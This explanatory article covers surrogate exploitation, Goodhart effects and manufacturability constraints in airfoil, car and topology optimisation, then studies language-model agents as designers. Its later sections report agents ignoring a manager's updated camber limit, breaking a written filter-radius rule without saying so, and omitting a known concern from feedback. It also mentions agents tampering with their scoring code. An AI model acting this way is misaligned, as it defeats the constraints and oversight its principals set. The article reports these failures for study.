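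Engineers usually represent manufacturability with limits on shape that a program can check. For a wing section, the simplest is a minimum trailing-edge thickness. A real edge needs some material, although a sharp one is convenient in theory. The AeroSandbox example sets the limit at 0.15% of the chord, which is 0.75 mm on a half-metre chord. The limit also affects the aerodynamics. On Dadone's section, the upper surface had to bend sharply about three quarters of the way back to leave enough thickness at the edge, and this contributed to the early separation.

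Concavity is also easy to detect, because the curvature of the surface changes sign at the edge of a hollow. But whether a hollow matters depends on how the surface is built. The film on *Daedalus* would have lifted away from one, but a builder laying composite material in a rigid mould can usually make a shallow hollow without trouble. A program can therefore measure a hollow exactly and still have no basis for deciding how many points to deduct.

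Surface tolerance is how far the finished surface may depart from the drawing. It matters most on wings designed to keep the boundary layer laminar. Obara and Holmes, in *Roughness and Waviness Requirements for Laminar Flow Surfaces*, estimated that laminar flow on the wing alone could cut a business jet's total drag by 12%. For flight at Mach 0.7 and 41,000 feet, they calculated that a surface wave 15 cm long may be up to 0.64 mm high where the air speeds up along the surface, and about 0.25 mm where its speed is steady. The 0.25 mm limit relies on a formula that nobody had verified for such fast flight.

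An optimiser that changes the pressure along a wing therefore also changes how accurately the factory must build it. Two wing sections with the same calculated drag can need very different levels of accuracy. The abstract of *Step Excrescence Effects for Manufacturing Tolerances on Laminar Flow Wings* (2010) states more generally that laminar flow wings can need significantly tighter tolerances than conventional ones, which affects whether they are practical.

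A single figure for the whole surface is a poor substitute for this. Dadone added up to 0.38 mm of material to the leading edge of a section with a 432 mm chord and calculated that it did no harm. In one case, maximum lift rose slightly. The same section appeared quite sensitive to small changes near the trailing edge. The shape of an error matters too. In a NASA flight test, a square step made the boundary layer turbulent immediately, while the flow over a rounded step of the same height stayed laminar for about another 60 cm. Obara and Holmes found that modern factories could already make panels smooth enough, and that the main difficulty was the steps and gaps where panels meet.

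### Topology optimisation

An airfoil optimiser changes an outline. Topology optimisation goes further and decides where in a given space to put material, including how many holes to leave. It divides the space into small cells and gives each a density $\rho$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A common objective is to make the part as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. Because a real part cannot have half-solid cells, a common formula makes them a bad bargain:

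$$E=E_{\min}+\rho^{p}\,(E_0-E_{\min})$$

Here $E$ is the stiffness of the cell's material, $E_0$ is the stiffness of solid material, and $E_{\min}$ is a tiny value that keeps the calculation stable. With $p=3$, a half-dense cell uses half the material but provides about an eighth of the stiffness.

This formulation does not limit how fine the details may be. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016) explain in their review, *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, that repeating a search with smaller cells can produce a completely different and more complex layout. The underlying mathematical problem has no final solution, so the details can keep getting finer. The search may also fill an area with a checkerboard of solid and empty cells because of a flaw in how the simulation handles them. Engineers therefore often treat the result as a concept and redraw it by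 hand. According to Lazarov and colleagues, redrawing can completely destroy the design's optimality.

One remedy is to build a minimum feature size into the search. A filter replaces each cell's density with a weighted average over all cells within a radius $R$, and a second step turns every cell whose average is above zero into solid material. A single solid cell then grows into a disc of radius $R$, so no part of the structure can be thinner than that disc. This doesn't prevent narrow gaps, which need a separate rule. In *Minimum length scale in topology optimization by geometric constraints*, Zhou, Lazarov and colleagues instead add constraints that let the engineer specify the minimum size directly.

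Kumar and Fernández (2022), in *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation*, control the sizes of members and gaps together. For each design, their program computes the intended version, one with thinner members and one with thicker members, as if manufacturing had removed too much or too little material. It then maximises the stiffness of the thin version. A member that vanishes in that version carries no load there, so the search tends to produce members thick enough to remain.

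### A printing rule that the optimiser can satisfy without printable parts

3D printers build parts in layers, and each layer needs something underneath it. A surface that leans out too far may sag or fail, so the usual rule sets a maximum overhang angle. In Kumar and Fernández's version, the program estimates the direction of the surface at each cell from the densities of neighbouring cells and compares it with this limit.

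This rule is a proxy for printability, and the optimiser can satisfy it with parts that still cannot be printed. To make the surface comply, it adds small triangles that point downward like icicles. Their sides are steep enough to pass, but the lowest point of each triangle has nothing beneath it when the printer reaches that layer. The triangles carry almost no load, so they add little stiffness.

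Kumar and Fernández identify the triangles by their lack of load and remove them. Other methods check the part layer by layer, in the order the printer would build it, but this takes more computation because the checks must run in sequence. Even a perfect check of the geometry would leave out heat and distortion during printing.

The result also depends on which way up the part is printed. A surface that overhangs in one position may be a vertical wall in another, and a poor choice of direction can lead to a weaker structure. Kumar and Fernández therefore include several directions in the optimisation and apply the least restrictive. A workshop could also print many parts that break the overhang rule by adding temporary supports and cutting them off afterwards, at extra cost in material and labour.

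### Calculated and measured performance

Tsai, Wilke and the Sikorsky engineers all reported simulated gains for their optimised sections, so their results cannot show how closely a manufactured part would match the simulation. Dadone compared calculated and measured lift for the VR-7, an existing rotor section developed for high lift and low drag. At half the speed of sound, one program predicted a maximum lift coefficient of 1.275 and a more suitable one predicted 1.44, but the wind-tunnel model reached 1.65.

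The calculated drag was too low until Dadone added an allowance for separated flow. The corrected figures agreed with measurements from one wind tunnel, but a second tunnel with more turbulent air gave different values. The VR-7 did not come from an automated search. An optimised section might differ more from its prediction, because a search can favour designs whose performance the program overestimates.

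Obara and Holmes compared a calculation with flight measurements for a surface with a known flaw, a wave 0.25 mm high and 64 mm long. The calculation showed disturbances growing over the wave, but not enough to end laminar flow early. In flight, the boundary layer stayed laminar to 40% of the chord, where the calculation had predicted separation. The result supports setting surface tolerances by calculation, at least for a single gentle wave.

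### Why any manufacturability score is a proxy

Suppose a company needs a bracket. It can print an intricate version for £60 each, or machine a plainer one for £25 each after spending £3,500 on tooling. Printing is cheaper for orders of fewer than 100 and machining is cheaper for orders of more than 100, so neither shape is easier to manufacture in general. The cheaper option also depends on the supplier, since a workshop that already owns suitable tooling could machine even a single bracket cheaply.

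A score that captured all this would need current prices, the machines available and the number of parts ordered. Engineers rarely have that information when a search begins, so they use minimum thicknesses and maximum angles, which summarise what has usually worked. Some of the relevant knowledge isn't written down, and engineers may think of it only when they see a shape that would be hard to build, as Drela did with the optimised *Daedalus* contours.

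Optimisation also makes the rules of thumb less reliable. In an ordinary part, few features are as thin as the process allows, but an optimiser rewarded for thinness will make many features that thin. Suppose a printer makes a wall of the minimum thickness correctly 99% of the time. If a part has 50 such walls and the failures are independent, the whole part will come out right only about 60% of the time, even though every wall meets the minimum-thickness rule.

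## Leaving something out and measuring it wrongly: two different failures

A printed part can fail even though every wall meets the minimum-thickness rule, because the rule does not cover everything that matters. When a requirement is left out like this, the score is right but incomplete. A design can also fail because the computer got a scored quantity wrong. Every surrogate overrates some designs, and a search for the highest score tends to end on one of them, a failure known as surrogate exploitation.

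### How to tell them apart

An engineer can tell the two failures apart by recalculating the scored quantities for the finished design with a more accurate simulation. The score will fall if the surrogate model's estimates were too favourable, but it will stay about the same if the design is unusable because the score omits a requirement.

The optimised *Daedalus* section passed this check when Sharpe and Hansman reanalysed it in XFoil, but it still had the hollow under the plastic film. Even a perfect drag calculation would not have removed the hollow, because the calculation did not include the film.

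Checking a design with a second simulation works only if the two simulations have different errors. NeuralFoil was trained on XFoil's results, so checking a NeuralFoil design with XFoil cannot reveal errors that NeuralFoil learned from XFoil. Passing the check is also not evidence that the score includes every requirement. A more detailed simulation may calculate an extra quantity, such as stress, and an engineer who sees it may notice that the score left it out, but calculating the original quantities more accurately would not reveal the omission.

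The two failures need different remedies. More training data or a better simulation can correct an inaccurate score, but neither adds a requirement that the score omits. An agent with access to the code or files that produce its score may tamper with them, which is a third failure.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

A surrogate can be right on average and still overrate the design that wins. Suppose the score $u$ is the true value $v$ plus a random error, that both are normally distributed, and that the error does not depend on $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are measured from their averages, the expected true value of a design with score $u$ is

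$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid u]=u\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this formula to describe the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

For example, suppose the true L/D of the candidate sections has a standard deviation of 8 points and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36, so the fraction is 64/(64 + 36) = 0.64. A section that scores 25 points above the mean is then, on average, 16 points better than the mean. The other 9 points are surrogate error, which a more accurate simulation will tend to remove.

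The gap widens as the search covers more candidates. The scores in this example have a standard deviation of 10. If $\kappa_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score averages $10\kappa_N$ and its true value averages $6.4\kappa_N$. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general form of this gap and identifies it with the "optimizer's curse" of decision analysis.

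| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 20.7 |
| 10,000 | 38.5 | 24.7 |

A larger search finds better designs, but it also finds designs with larger errors that happen to raise their scores, and we can't tell them apart by score. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's score by 23 points but its true value by only 15. With errors of this kind, a longer search still improves the design, but by less than the score indicates.

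Errors also affect a search that changes a design one step at a time and keeps every apparent improvement. Suppose a change lowers L/D by 1 point and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 points, so the designer accepts a change that appears to raise L/D by about half a point, on average, but actually lowers it by 1.

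The formula depends on its assumptions. If the surrogate tends to overrate the best designs most, the fraction falls, as Majka and El-Mhamdi showed for normal distributions. In the L/D example, a covariance of 20 between value and error lowers it from 0.64 to 0.60. Rare, enormous errors are much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, and the two are independent, selecting ever higher scores eventually returns the expected true value to the average of all candidates, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. A simulation that occasionally breaks down and returns a drag close to zero could produce such errors.

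### Accurate on average, wrong at the optimum

A surrogate's errors tend to be larger for designs unlike those in its training data, and an optimiser can search systematically among those designs.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, call one result of measuring a requirement wrongly the "optimization illusion". They design inductors and transformers, which are tiny metal coils on chips for high-frequency radio. A full electromagnetic simulation of a coil is slow, so engineers often search with a neural network that predicts the coil's behaviour. The search may find a coil whose predicted behaviour matches the target almost exactly, while the full simulation shows a large mismatch. This can happen even if the network was accurate on held-out test data, because those data resemble the training data and the search can reach designs that don't, especially near the limits of achievable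 performance.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with the quality factor, which is higher when a coil loses less energy. The predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but their peaks are far enough apart for the coil to miss its target. To reduce such errors, the team chose half of its training examples to cover performance ranges that had few examples. Their method also simulates the final layout in full and resumes the search if the layout fails. In one test, it took 0.03 hours to find an inductor with a slightly higher quality factor than the one an evolutionary search found in 29 hours. The 0.03 hours cannot include the 5,000 simulations that supplied the training data.

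*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example with one setting that can vary between 0 and 1. A simple model fitted to data from randomly chosen settings is accurate on average and passes a check on separate data. The model predicts the best outcome at a setting of 1, but the real outcome there is zero, so none of the predicted gain is real. The average covers all settings, while the optimiser uses only the prediction at 1.

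### Confidence scores

NeuralFoil gives each prediction a confidence score between 0 and 1. To train the program, Sharpe and Hansman generated about 7.9 million combinations of airfoil and flow conditions and ran them in XFoil, which reached a solution for 56%. The neural network learned from those solutions to predict lift, drag and other quantities. It also learned to predict whether XFoil would reach a solution, and the confidence score comes from this second prediction.

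A neural network can give a high score by accident for inputs unlike any in its training data. Sharpe and Hansman therefore subtract a distance:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-d^2)}}$$

Here $r$ is the network's raw output, and $d$ is the distance from the centre of the training data to the new case, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the inputs. If $r$ is 30, for example, the confidence is 0.99 when $d^2$ is 25 and below 0.01 when $d^2$ is 35. Far from the data, $r$ grows at most in proportion to $d$, so $d^2$ outgrows it and the confidence falls towards zero in every direction.

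The score is roughly an estimate of whether XFoil would find a solution. That solution can be wrong, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the drag is right.

An engineer can require a minimum confidence during the search. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) tested removing this requirement while optimising an airfoil for a short landing. Without it, the optimiser exploited the model, and confidence in the result dropped to nearly zero.

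An aircraft needs a limit on pitching moment however good the simulation is, but a perfect simulation would make a limit based on confidence in its predictions unnecessary. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) draws this distinction for one of its own constraints, a limit on the lift of a pointed body flying straight into the oncoming air. The constraint excludes shapes for which the surrogate's predictions contradict each other, even though those shapes could be aerodynamically acceptable.

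### Why a pessimistic model helps

XFoil often returns no usable answer for an ambitious shape, which leaves the optimiser with no direction to move in. Sharpe and Hansman argue that even a rough answer is better, because it can guide the search back to reasonable airfoils. They also recommend making the model slightly pessimistic where its predictions are uncertain, for example by overestimating drag.

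If the model underestimates the drag of an unfamiliar section, the search moves toward that section and may return it as the winner. The search moves away from a section whose drag is overestimated, and at worst misses an improvement.

Suppose a familiar section has a predicted drag coefficient of 0.0100 and an unfamiliar one has 0.0095. If the model adds 10% to the drag of unfamiliar sections, the unfamiliar one rises to 0.0105 and the familiar one wins. An unfamiliar section with a prediction of 0.0085 would still win, at 0.0094. The search can therefore choose an unfamiliar section, but only if its predicted drag is low enough to outweigh the added 10%.

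NeuralFoil has a bias of this kind near the speed of sound. Its simple formula usually overestimates the drag from shock waves, which steers an optimiser away from thick sections with strong shocks.

### Airfoils that score 700

ShapeBench provides a fast surrogate for each of its 103 tasks and, where feasible, a detailed simulation to check the result. In one task, the optimiser maximises an airfoil's lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) at an angle of attack of 5°. Fazliani and colleagues explain that thin, highly cambered sections have the highest predicted L/D and the lowest confidence. Without constraints, the search ends on aerodynamically meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. The task therefore requires a confidence above 0.90 and a pitching moment coefficient no lower than −0.133. It also limits the geometry.

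The unconstrained problem has both failures. Camber takes the section into a region where NeuralFoil is unreliable and strengthens the nose-down moment. A more accurate simulation would correct the L/D, but the section would still have an unacceptable moment. The confidence limit guards against the inaccurate score, and the moment limit adds the missing requirement.

The optimisers enforced these limits by subtracting 500 points for a complete violation of any one constraint, and proportionally less for a partial one. An airfoil with a predicted L/D of 700 and no confidence would therefore score at most 200, while the best acceptable designs scored about 360.

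Even with the constraints, the predictions were too high. Fazliani and colleagues took the best design from each of four optimisers, refined it with a gradient method and recalculated its L/D in XFoil. The refined sections were almost identical, and their L/D in XFoil was about 327, 9% below the predicted value of about 360. For some other designs the gap reached 18%. All four optimisers used the same surrogate, so their agreement had not revealed the error.

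The team attributes the larger gaps partly to designs at the edge of the confidence limit and partly to dividing lift by drag, which can compound the errors in each. For example, if a surrogate overestimates lift by 3% and underestimates drag by 6%, the ratio is nearly 10% too high. In the six-point *Daedalus* task, which scores drag alone, the error was at most 2.7% for any optimiser's best design.

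Surrogate errors can also lead a design to violate a constraint. NeuralFoil's moment coefficients were wrong by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit, so the team tightened the limit to −0.125 during refinement to keep the final sections acceptable in XFoil.

### Cars with drooping rears

Another ShapeBench task minimises the drag coefficient of an estate car. The optimiser controls 20 parameters, such as overall size, the angle of the rear underside and the position of the mirrors, and the only constraints are a range for each. Four optimisers all reached a drag coefficient of about 0.065, roughly a third of what the most streamlined production cars achieve. The best-scoring cars drooped so far at the rear that they had almost no ground clearance, and 13 of the 20 parameters were at the ends of their ranges.

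Omission explains part of this, since the problem did not require ground clearance or room for passengers. The drag coefficient formula also divides the force by a fixed area of 2.37 square metres, even though the optimiser may shrink the whole car to 80% of its original size. Shrinking it that far reduces its frontal area to 64% of the original, so the coefficient falls by about a third even if the shape is no better. The winning car was at this minimum size, and dividing its drag by 64% of the fixed area gives a coefficient of about 0.10.

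That figure is still implausibly low, which suggests that the surrogate was wrong as well. Nobody could check by simulating the new design, because the dataset contains finished simulations but no program for running new ones. Fazliani and colleagues instead narrowed the parameter ranges, and even more parameters moved to the ends of their ranges, which they took as evidence that the optimiser was exploiting errors in the surrogate. This is suggestive, but an accurate simulation could produce the same pattern if smaller, lower cars really do have less drag. A minimum ground clearance would remove the droop without making the remaining drag predictions more accurate.

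The team had more conclusive evidence for a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wing form one shape. The original score counted only friction, leaving out the drag that comes from pressure. When the team added pressure drag, the optimisers produced a stubby aircraft with an aspect ratio (the square of the span divided by the wing area) of about 1, and its predicted drag coefficient was between 0.003 and 0.004. Classical theory gives a minimum for the drag that comes with lift:

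$$C_{D,\min}=\frac{C_L^2}{\pi\,AR}=\frac{0.206^2}{\pi\times 1.02}\approx 0.013$$

The surrogate's prediction was therefore physically impossible. Requiring an aspect ratio of at least 2.5 raised the predicted drag to between 0.006 and 0.007, but the theoretical minimum with that constraint is 0.005, which leaves almost nothing for friction. Correcting the omission had moved the search to a region where the surrogate was badly wrong, and the new constraint moved it to another such region.

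### The diagnostic suite

ShapeBench includes a two-stage diagnostic suite for designs with high scores but doubtful physics. First, a program runs fixed checks for invalid inputs, extreme geometry and implausible forces. A language model then examines the results alongside images of the design and the airflow, identifies the likely failure and recommends fixes.

In the published report on one drooping car, all six input checks passed, and so did all four aerodynamic checks, because they accepted any drag coefficient between 0 and 1.5. The three geometry checks gave warnings, including that 16 of the 20 parameters were close to a limit and that the angle changes added up to 47°, against a threshold of 26°. From these warnings and the images, the language model rated the risk of surrogate exploitation high and the design's physical credibility low. It recommended a detailed flow simulation,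 which addresses the wrong measurement, and a ground-clearance constraint, which addresses the missing requirement.

Catching one obviously odd car does not show how often the suite would miss a subtler fault or reject a good design. Parameters at their limits are only weak evidence of a fault by themselves, since a sound optimum often lies on a constraint.

### When a model may replace an experiment

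Checking the final design can catch one bad winner. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, ask more broadly when engineers can rely on a surrogate's choices. Under their main rule, engineers may use predictions to choose what to try next, but only true evaluations, meaning experiments or full simulations, to decide which candidates to reject, when to stop and what result to report. They prove that if a search follows this rule, all its certified conclusions are correct with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however bad the surrogate is, although a bad one wastes experiments.

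High average accuracy gives no such protection. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can explain almost all the variation between candidates and still rank the worst one first. In one of their tests, two versions of the same simple model overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of randomly chosen candidates by more than a set tolerance. When each version picked its top-rated candidate from 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

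They therefore audit the selections by drawing a random pool of candidates, letting the surrogate pick one, evaluating that pick properly and repeating the process. If about 300 rounds pass without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05.

A less demanding audit, which took 120 true evaluations, qualified a surrogate to search for the top 1% of 15,625 neural-network designs. The search then needed 25 times fewer true evaluations per certified design than random testing. Counting the audit and 200 training evaluations, a campaign that produced 100 designs needed 14 times fewer. Random testing is a weak baseline, however, and Ma and Zhao acknowledge that a better search without a surrogate could narrow the gap.

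Certifying the best option on a fixed list can take far more work than recommending one without a certificate. In one test with 1,152 options and noisy evaluations, a certificate accurate to 5% of the range took an average of 480,555 evaluations, compared with 340 for a recommendation alone.

A licence lapses if the trained model or the source of candidates changes. This limits its use in a design loop, where the candidates change as the search progresses. For the wings in *WingBench*, 120 detailed simulations would take about 3,600 processor-core hours, nearly four times the agent's total allowance. The licence also covers only what the experiment measures, so an audit of L/D could license a surrogate that keeps selecting wings no tail can balance.

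## Language-model agents as designers

An ordinary optimiser cannot flag a wing that no tail could balance. A language model might, because it was trained on textbooks and reports that explain trim. It could do so when turning a request into requirements, reviewing candidates or setting up the final search. *Toward Autonomous Engineering Design* (Kumar and Karniadakis, 2025) records in unusual detail how agents designed an airfoil, and includes enough of what each agent wrote for readers to follow individual requirements from one step to the next.

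### Two agents and a manager

The design agent, which runs on OpenAI's gpt-4o, generates wing sections, computes their lift, drag and pitching moment with NeuralFoil, and revises them. The reviewing agent, which runs on Google's gemini-2.5-flash, writes the requirements. It then examines a plot of each section alongside the computed values and marks the section valid or invalid. A human manager starts the work, can overrule the reviewer and decides when to stop.

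Each agent can look up facts in its own knowledge graph, a network of concepts and the relationships between them. A third agent built both graphs from 50 articles and reports on NACA airfoils. The reviewer's graph has about 700 concepts and covers fabrication and testing as well as design, while the design agent's has about 50.

The manager asked for a NACA four-digit section with the highest L/D at Mach 0.6 and zero angle of attack. Three numbers define such a section. NACA 9512, for example, has a maximum camber of 9% halfway along the chord and is 12% thick.

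The reviewing agent expanded this request into a long list of requirements. It limited camber to 9% and thickness to between 6% and 20%. It also required a shape that conventional methods can make, performance that doesn't collapse when conditions differ slightly from the design condition, and a critical Mach number above 0.6. (The critical Mach number is the flight speed, as a fraction of the speed of sound, at which air somewhere on the section first becomes supersonic.) The manager had mentioned none of these, so the agent supplied requirements that the score omitted. It did not include the pitching moment, although Kumar and Karniadakis give a maximum moment as an example of a requirement this step might produce.

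The new requirements were not equally easy to check. The upper limit on thickness came from a statement in the knowledge graph that drag becomes excessive above about 20%. The agent also retrieved the principle that manufacturability is important and connected to thickness, but the resulting requirement contained no number.

### The first candidates

The design agent sampled 100 sections spread across the range of each variable. It discarded those with a lift coefficient below 0.5 and sent the top ten to the reviewer. At zero angle of attack, all the lift comes from camber, which also produces the nose-down moment. The lift filter therefore tended to remove the sections with the weakest moments before the review.

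Section 78 was only 4.59% thick and had an L/D of 134, slightly higher than the section the team eventually chose. The reviewer rejected it because it was below the 6% minimum thickness, and added that such a thin section would be hard to make and might lack strength.

In its reasoning, the reviewer also listed the section's moment coefficient of −0.322, warned that it might affect stability and suggested moving the camber forward. It then noted that the primary objective was L/D. The feedback it sent to the design agent in the same review did not mention the moment.

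The reviewer rejected another section, number 36, because its camber was 9.2%, above the 9% limit. A simple filter could have caught both violations, which arose only because the design agent had sampled thicknesses from 1% to 40% and cambers up to 9.5%, outside the reviewer's limits.

### Three revisions

The table follows the design from the first candidates to the final section. A dash means that Kumar and Karniadakis report no value.

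| Section | Camber and its position | Thickness | Lift coefficient | L/D | Moment coefficient | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8.0% at 69% | 11.3% | 1.244 | 245 | – | Passed |
| 36 | 9.2% at 66% | 6.7% | 1.42 | 331 | – | Rejected on camber |
| 78 | 7.6% at 77% | 4.59% | 1.142 | 134 | −0.322 | Rejected on thickness |
| NACA 9512 | 9% at 50% | 12% | 1.135 | 206 | −0.272 | Passed, then overruled |
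| NACA 5412 | 5% at 40% | 12% | 0.582 | 101 | – | Passed, then overruled |
| NACA 7412 | 7% at 40% | 12% | 0.808 | 132 | – | Chosen for optimisation |
| Final section | Free outline | – | 0.811 | 184 | – | Process ended |

For the first revision, the design agent proposed NACA 9512. It moved the camber forward to the middle of the chord because the reviewer and the knowledge graph both indicated that this would increase lift. At a fixed angle of attack of zero, moving the camber forward reduces lift, and NACA 9512 has less lift than section 22 despite having more camber.

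The reviewer approved NACA 9512 and mentioned its pitching-moment coefficient of −0.272 only as something to improve. The manager overruled the reviewer and asked for camber between 1% and 6% and a better moment. The design agent proposed NACA 5412, which had less than half the L/D, and wrote that the new section was meant to optimise the moment. The reviewer approved it without mentioning the moment.

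Next, the manager asked for a lift coefficient close to 0.7, and the reviewer suggested NACA 6412 or NACA 7412. The design agent chose NACA 7412. In its reasoning, it gave the original camber limit of 0% to 9% instead of the manager's newer one, and it did not mention the pitching moment.

Kumar and Karniadakis explain the extra camber as necessary to meet competing requirements, but their figures suggest that less would have been enough. The lift coefficient was 0.582 with 5% camber and 0.808 with 7%, so it would have been about 0.70 with 6%. NACA 6412 would have met both the lift target and the manager's camber limit, whereas NACA 7412 exceeded the target by 15% and broke the limit.

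Thin-airfoil theory provides a rough estimate of the missing moments. It predicts the lift of all three revised sections to within 3%, and gives moment coefficients of about −0.13 for NACA 5412 and −0.19 for NACA 7412. The manager's first intervention had therefore roughly halved the moment, and the extra camber then undid more than a third of that improvement.

### The final optimisation

In the last step, an optimiser started from NACA 7412 and could change the whole outline to maximise L/D at the same single operating point. The only reported constraints were the software's default limits on local thickness and the trailing edge. Drag fell by 28%, lift hardly changed, and L/D rose from 132 to 184.

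Most of the requirements from the earlier rounds had no effect on this search. It had no constraints on camber, moment or performance away from the scored condition. It also did not have to keep the section in the four-digit family, although the reviewer had cited that family's rules when it rejected a camber of 9.2%. The process then ended without another review.

Kumar and Karniadakis report the final aerofoil's lift and drag but not its pitching moment, although NeuralFoil calculates all three together. Drela's optimiser tended to make an unconstrained moment more negative, and the moment was also unconstrained in Kumar and Karniadakis's study.

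They also report no critical Mach number for any section. The reviewer had raised it in its feedback on sections 22 and 36, on NACA 9512 and twice on NACA 5412, each time as something to check later. A rough value takes one line. For conventional sections, a textbook rule called the Korn equation estimates the Mach number at which drag starts to rise steeply as $0.87-t-C_L/10$, where $t$ is the thickness as a fraction of the chord. The critical Mach number is about 0.11 lower. For NACA 7412 this gives

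$$M_{\text{crit}}\approx 0.87-0.12-0.08-0.11=0.56$$

The rule is crude, but it suggests that the chosen section missed the 0.6 requirement. No agent had the task of calculating the number, so the reviewer's reminders had no effect.

### What a single demonstration can establish

This was one design project with no repeat runs. Kumar and Karniadakis did not try the same task without the reviewer, or with an ordinary optimiser that had the same limits on camber and thickness. The reviewing agent raised the issue of manufacturability without a prompt from the user, and the design agent later overlooked a limit it had obeyed one round earlier. A single run cannot show how often either happens, or whether the agents produced a better section than a short script would have.

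It also does not separate the agents' contribution from the manager's. The reviewer commented on the pitching moment of NACA 9512 but still passed the airfoil, and the manager turned that comment into a requirement. Newer language models have since replaced both of those used, and they might keep track of requirements better.

### An AI judge of appearance

Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026), in *TO-Agents*, ran a larger experiment that included a comparison group. Their agents designed a beam and a phone stand by topology optimisation, and the human designer wanted both to branch like a tree. A vision-language model was given images of each result and changed the solver's settings. A second model, the judge, scored each design from 1 to 5. The team ran the process ten times for each product, with four revisions per run.

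The judge's instructions restrict it to visual complexity, so its score omits stiffness, strength and ease of printing. In one run, the agent reduced the material from 15% of the available space to 3%, and the score rose from 3 to 4.5. Removing material makes even the best layout less stiff, but the score could not reflect that loss. The score fell only when the agent went down to 2%, which left too little material for many branches. After another agent had added solid supports, Stewart and colleagues did print several of the phone stands to check that they were sound.

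When scores stopped rising, the agent tended to change many settings together. In one run, after two scores of 4, it made six changes at once, including tripling the amount of material, refining the simulation grid and reducing the filter radius, which controls how fine the details can be. The score dropped to 1, and the judge described the result as "almost a monolithic shell". The agent could not tell from a single score which of the six changes had caused the drop. It recovered by returning to an earlier design.

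Bundling several changes into one revision can also make a bad change look good. In another run, the agent increased the filter radius to make the members thinner, although a larger radius makes them thicker. It made two helpful changes in the same revision, and the score rose to 4. The agent then increased the radius twice more, and the score fell to 3 before the agent reversed course.

The agents had a written rule not to reduce the filter radius below 1.5, which was in effect a crude manufacturing requirement. In one beam run, the agent recommended 1.0 and then 0.5 without mentioning the rule, then cited it in the third revision and went back to 1.5. Stewart and colleagues list this among the system's failures, but it contradicts their conclusion that the agents consistently respected design constraints.

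Feedback clearly helped the agents improve the quality that the judge scored. With it, at least one design matched the designer's wishes in six of the ten phone-stand runs, compared with one in ten when the agent had no images or history. The judge's scores were only a rough guide to human ratings. They exactly matched those of four human raters 32% of the time for the phone stand and 20% for the beam, while pairs of humans agreed exactly at least 40% of the time on both.

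### Choosing parts for a robot

Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026), in *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, tested more directly whether a model can infer unstated requirements. They asked GPT-5.5 to choose parts from catalogues for a small quadcopter and a wheeled line-following robot. They gave it the performance requirements in words and told it to minimise cost, maximise speed or maximise payload. They did not give it their detailed engineering constraints, 34 for the quadcopter and 61 for the wheeled robot.

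Many of these constraints are coupled. For example, a bigger battery lengthens the flight but adds weight, so the motors need more power and the electronics that feed them must carry more current.

The team ran each of the six tasks five times and could not verify any of the 30 designs as feasible. Twenty-three broke at least one constraint. The other seven could not be fully checked because the catalogue lacked a necessary figure, often a motor's continuous power rating. The design choices responded to the objective, so some designs looked good on cost, speed or payload, but their parts did not necessarily work together.

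The result depends partly on the engineering model that set the constraints, which GPT-5.5 drafted and a designer corrected. Another engineer might have written different constraints. When an expert independently wrote a second model for the wheeled robot, only 29 of the expert's 69 best designs met all the constraints of the first model, and only 7 of the first model's 34 best designs met all the constraints of the second. The two models differed most on battery life, including how much of a battery's listed energy is usable. Even so, 29 of 69 is much better than the language model's 0 of 15 on that robot.

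GPT-5.5 was more useful when it wrote the constraints and a conventional optimiser chose the parts, though its drafts still needed correction. Of the 43 best designs under an early version of the wheeled-robot model, 19 broke at least one constraint in the final version. Some of the corrections came from observations of physical robots, which general engineering knowledge could not have replaced.

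### The scores in WingBench and *Engineering.ai*

In *WingBench*, where agents design wings for flight near the speed of sound, Yang and colleagues score each wing on the geometric mean of its L/D at Mach 0.79, 0.82 and 0.85, with lift held fixed. Neither the score nor any constraint covers pitching moment, structural strength or manufacture. A wing counts as valid if all three simulations finish and return a plausible L/D and angle of attack, which is a much weaker condition than being possible to build and fly.

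The agents added some rules of their own. After a simulation failed, one agent reduced extreme sweep and began to screen shapes for problems with the simulation grid. Another found that the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic and penalised wings that differed greatly from known ones. Both rules addressed problems that appeared in the benchmark's feedback. A limit on pitching moment would not have helped the agents in this way and might have lowered their scores.

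The small-drone study, *Engineering.ai*, used a weighted score to choose among four standard sections:

$$J=0.6\,\frac{L/D}{(L/D)_{\max}}+0.4\left(1-\frac{N-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the predicted noise level. The system kept these weights fixed, unlike *TurboAgent*, which resets its weights during a run. The noise term did not affect the choice, because all four sections were predicted to be equally loud at any given speed. The system therefore chose on aerodynamic performance and picked NACA 4412, which had the highest L/D, 28.9. That comparison was uneven, because the sections did not all fly at the same angles of attack.

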